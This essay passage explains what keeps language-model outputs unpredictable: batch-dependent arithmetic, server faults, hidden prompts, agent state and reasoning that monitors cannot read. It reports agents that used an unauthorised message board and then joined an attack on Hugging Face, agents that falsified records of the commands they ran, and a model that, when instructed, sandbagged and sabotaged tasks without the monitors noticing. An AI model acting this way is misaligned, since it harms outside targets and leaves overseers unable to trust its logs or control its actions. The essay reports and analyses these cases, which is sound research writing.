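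*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's calculation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could do at most 200 layers' worth of calculation between written tokens, which is tiny compared with what a long chain of thought allows. Sebastian Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger can also reduce the number of reasoning tokens it needs. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's figure until OpenAI publishes more about the architecture.

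Even if a model were heavily looped, anyone who had its weights and inputs and could run it could observe its entire internal state. Only people who rely on reading the text would lose information.

### Other people's requests

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the differences to the number of requests a server handles at once.

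Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Servers process requests in batches. In a large batch, each processing unit can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some units would be idle, so the software may split a request's sum among several units and then combine their results. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which very slightly changes the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this change can reverse their ranking, and from then on the model continues a different text.

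The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

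Someone who knew these counts could have predicted "Queens" with 99.2% confidence, but their best guess at the whole answer would have been right only 7.8% of the time.

The lab found that the routines a model uses to produce text add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. This ruled out a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The server is deterministic given all the requests that arrive, but it looks random to one user because she can't see the other requests, just as Ashby's second observer couldn't see part of the box.

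A server may also get slightly different numbers if it rebuilds the cache from the text instead of reading stored results, even though the cache holds no extra information. Suppose the software adds up results in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four, and this different grouping can slightly change the results.

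Consistent arithmetic makes a server slower. In the lab's test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding consistent arithmetic to SGLang, a program for running language models. An observer would still need the same hardware and software version to be sure of identical results.

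### Which server answered

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes larger differences between servers. Three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic.
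- From 25 August, an error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit. A few people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai words in the answer.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed an older fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

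Because of the compiler fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result could also depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

The routing fault was more persistent because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. The choice of server was therefore part of the service's state, and a user could in principle have learned about it from the answers.

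Suppose a wrong server gives a bad answer 50% of the time and a right one 5% of the time, and that a conversation always stays on one server. If 0.8% of conversations start on a wrong server, a user who gets one bad answer has about a 7% chance of being on one. This rises to 45% after two bad answers in a row and 89% after three. She could then start a new conversation. But in August 2025 users didn't know the fault existed, so they had no reason to do the calculation.

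Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults together produced a confusing mixture of complaints. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its list of affected models on 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its page of dated updates on the incident. The company published the full account five days later, six weeks after the first fault began.

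These faults changed how some servers calculated, even though the weights and the user's text could be the same. An observer who knew both would have predicted the wrong probabilities, because she would have assumed that every server worked as intended.

### Text and settings that users don't see

Companies usually place their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. If a service has a memory, its software may also insert notes from earlier conversations. Two people can then send identical first messages and get different answers because one has a stored note such as "prefers short answers". Changing the system prompt can affect everybody at once, even if the weights stay the same.

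OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions several conditions of this kind. A safeguard called safety context combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI has also trained the model so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, stricter limits apply on subjects such as romantic roleplay. An adult misclassified as a minor may therefore get a refusal she couldn't have predicted from her message.

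Users also can't tell from a model's name which version they are getting. In the same document, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions, so they may differ from those it published at launch. Someone who tests a model in March and uses it under the same name in June may be relying on tests of a different version.

Users may also see little of the model's written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that OpenAI deliberately hid the chain of thought of its early reasoning model o1-preview. The main reason was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, which could have changed it, and a lesser one was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Hiding the reasoning could help keep it informative for OpenAI's researchers, but it withholds text that affects the answer from everyone else. Even with the weights and her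 own conversation, a user couldn't calculate the next token's probabilities unless she could also reproduce the hidden text.

A summary of a model's chain of thought may tell an observer what the reasoning was about, but it omits the exact tokens, which the model's calculation depends on. Two chains of thought with the same summary could lead to different probabilities for the next token.

Even a complete transcript can be misleading if the software has dropped some of the text from the model's context. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many in between. To calculate the next token, an observer would have to know which tokens the software had dropped and whether it had recomputed the stored results for the rest, because results from before the cut may still depend on discarded text.

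### Files, tools and messages

An agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly and gives access to tools, such as a web browser or a file system. Some of its state can be outside the model. Suppose an agent records in a file whether the lamp is on, and the software then clears its conversation. The agent can carry on as before once it reads the file. An observer who has the weights and the new conversation, but not the file, is in the neighbour's position.

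Once the agent has read the file, the file's contents are part of the text. The observer can then explain what the agent does next, but she could have predicted it only by looking at the file first. A web page is even harder to account for, because somebody may change it between her prediction and the agent's visit.

If agents can write to one another, each one's next input may depend on the state of many others. The largest documented case comes from a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised shared message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company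 that hosts AI models.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Anyone who followed only one agent would have seen it act on messages from hundreds of other runs. The agents' weights had not changed since they found the message board, but much of the information affecting their behaviour was now there.

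Wijk of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. Run transparency, Creel's term for knowledge of a program as it ran on a particular occasion, therefore requires a log that the program can't alter.

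### How far written reasoning reveals the state

A chain of thought affects a model's later output in the same way as any other text. People also read it as a description of how the model reaches its answer. Even if it describes the calculation poorly, recomputing an ordinary transformer's state always requires the chain's exact tokens.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended more work on the method but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour.

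The method works less well for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that incriminating information is less likely to appear in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, an earlier model. In the tests, a second model was given Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and was asked about what Astra had done. For example, the experimenters added a hint to a task and asked the second model whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer.

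Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes little or none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but it persisted in some tests. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave in its reasoning seemed unrelated. However, its final answers in that test acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did.

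Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra, but this was partly because Astra was less skilled at concealment. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's leak was easier to spot.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal useful reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The range of such tasks may be growing, because Astra can do considerably more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

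The strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitors, so it doesn't show how often Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the shorter reasoning also appeared in tests without any instruction to hide. An observer who finds nothing suspicious in a short or empty chain of thought has learned little about what the model was calculating.

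OpenAI is "quite confident" that the change in Astra's architecture does not explain its greater control over its own reasoning. Pachocki expects written reasoning to become less reliable for other reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without it. He hopes that monitors with access to activations, such as more advanced probes, can recover some of what the written reasoning leaves out.

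### Cases that came to light afterwards

The companies that ran the systems published most of these accounts after the event. Thinking Machines Lab is an exception, because it studied an open model on equipment it controlled and could repeat the experiment. Anthropic's figures for misrouted requests come from records that outsiders can't check. Wijk and colleagues saw much more than most outsiders do, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, could remove confidential details, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They had to paraphrase the rest.

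The cases can show that a hidden condition made a difference at least once, but not how common such conditions are. A Thai word in an English answer is easy to report, but a fault that made one answer in a hundred slightly less accurate might never be discovered.

Later investigation established the cause more firmly for some models than for others. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the compiler fault in a small test program and confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 they relied on user reports that fitted the same fault, so the evidence for that explanation came partly from the answers it was meant to explain. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but they reversed the change there as well. Nobody can say with confidence which bad answers from Sonnet 4, if any, the change had caused.

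### What disclosure would make predictable

An observer who has a model's published weights can calculate the probability of each possible next token after any text she supplies. The service also supplies text to the model, and a published system prompt shows her some of it. What she can predict depends on whether she has the weights, the system prompt, or both.

| What the observer has | What she can predict | What can still surprise her |
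| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights only | Probabilities after a text of her choice | Hidden text in the real service |
| The complete prompt and access to the service, but no weights | How often each kind of answer occurs, by asking repeatedly | A new version, or a server that works differently |
| Weights and all the text so far | Probabilities for the next token, apart from small numerical differences | The random draw |
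| Weights, all the text, the seed, the settings and the exact arithmetic | Every token until the next outside input | New messages and results from tools |
| A log that arrives after the event | Later behaviour that depends on conditions still in force | Conditions that have changed since |

The seed is useless without the other items, and reproducing an answer from it requires accurate arithmetic. Suppose small numerical differences change the drawn token once in every 10,000 draws. The chance of reproducing a 1,000-token answer is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 100,000-token agent run, it is about 1 in 22,000.

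A company could keep the seed secret until a run was over and then release it with the weights and the full text. Anyone with the right hardware and software could then check that the model had produced the published record, though nobody could have used the seed to predict the run. The owner of a Blum-Blum-Shub machine does much the same by revealing its starting state. The company could also record tool results, so that an investigator wouldn't have to reconstruct web pages and files that had since changed.

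Most users would gain more from simpler information, such as a notice that the version or system prompt had changed, so they would know when their earlier experience might no longer apply. If Anthropic's service had shown which group of servers handled each request, users who got a run of bad answers in August 2025 could have checked with each other whether those answers came from the same group, without seeing any weights, private conversations or seeds.
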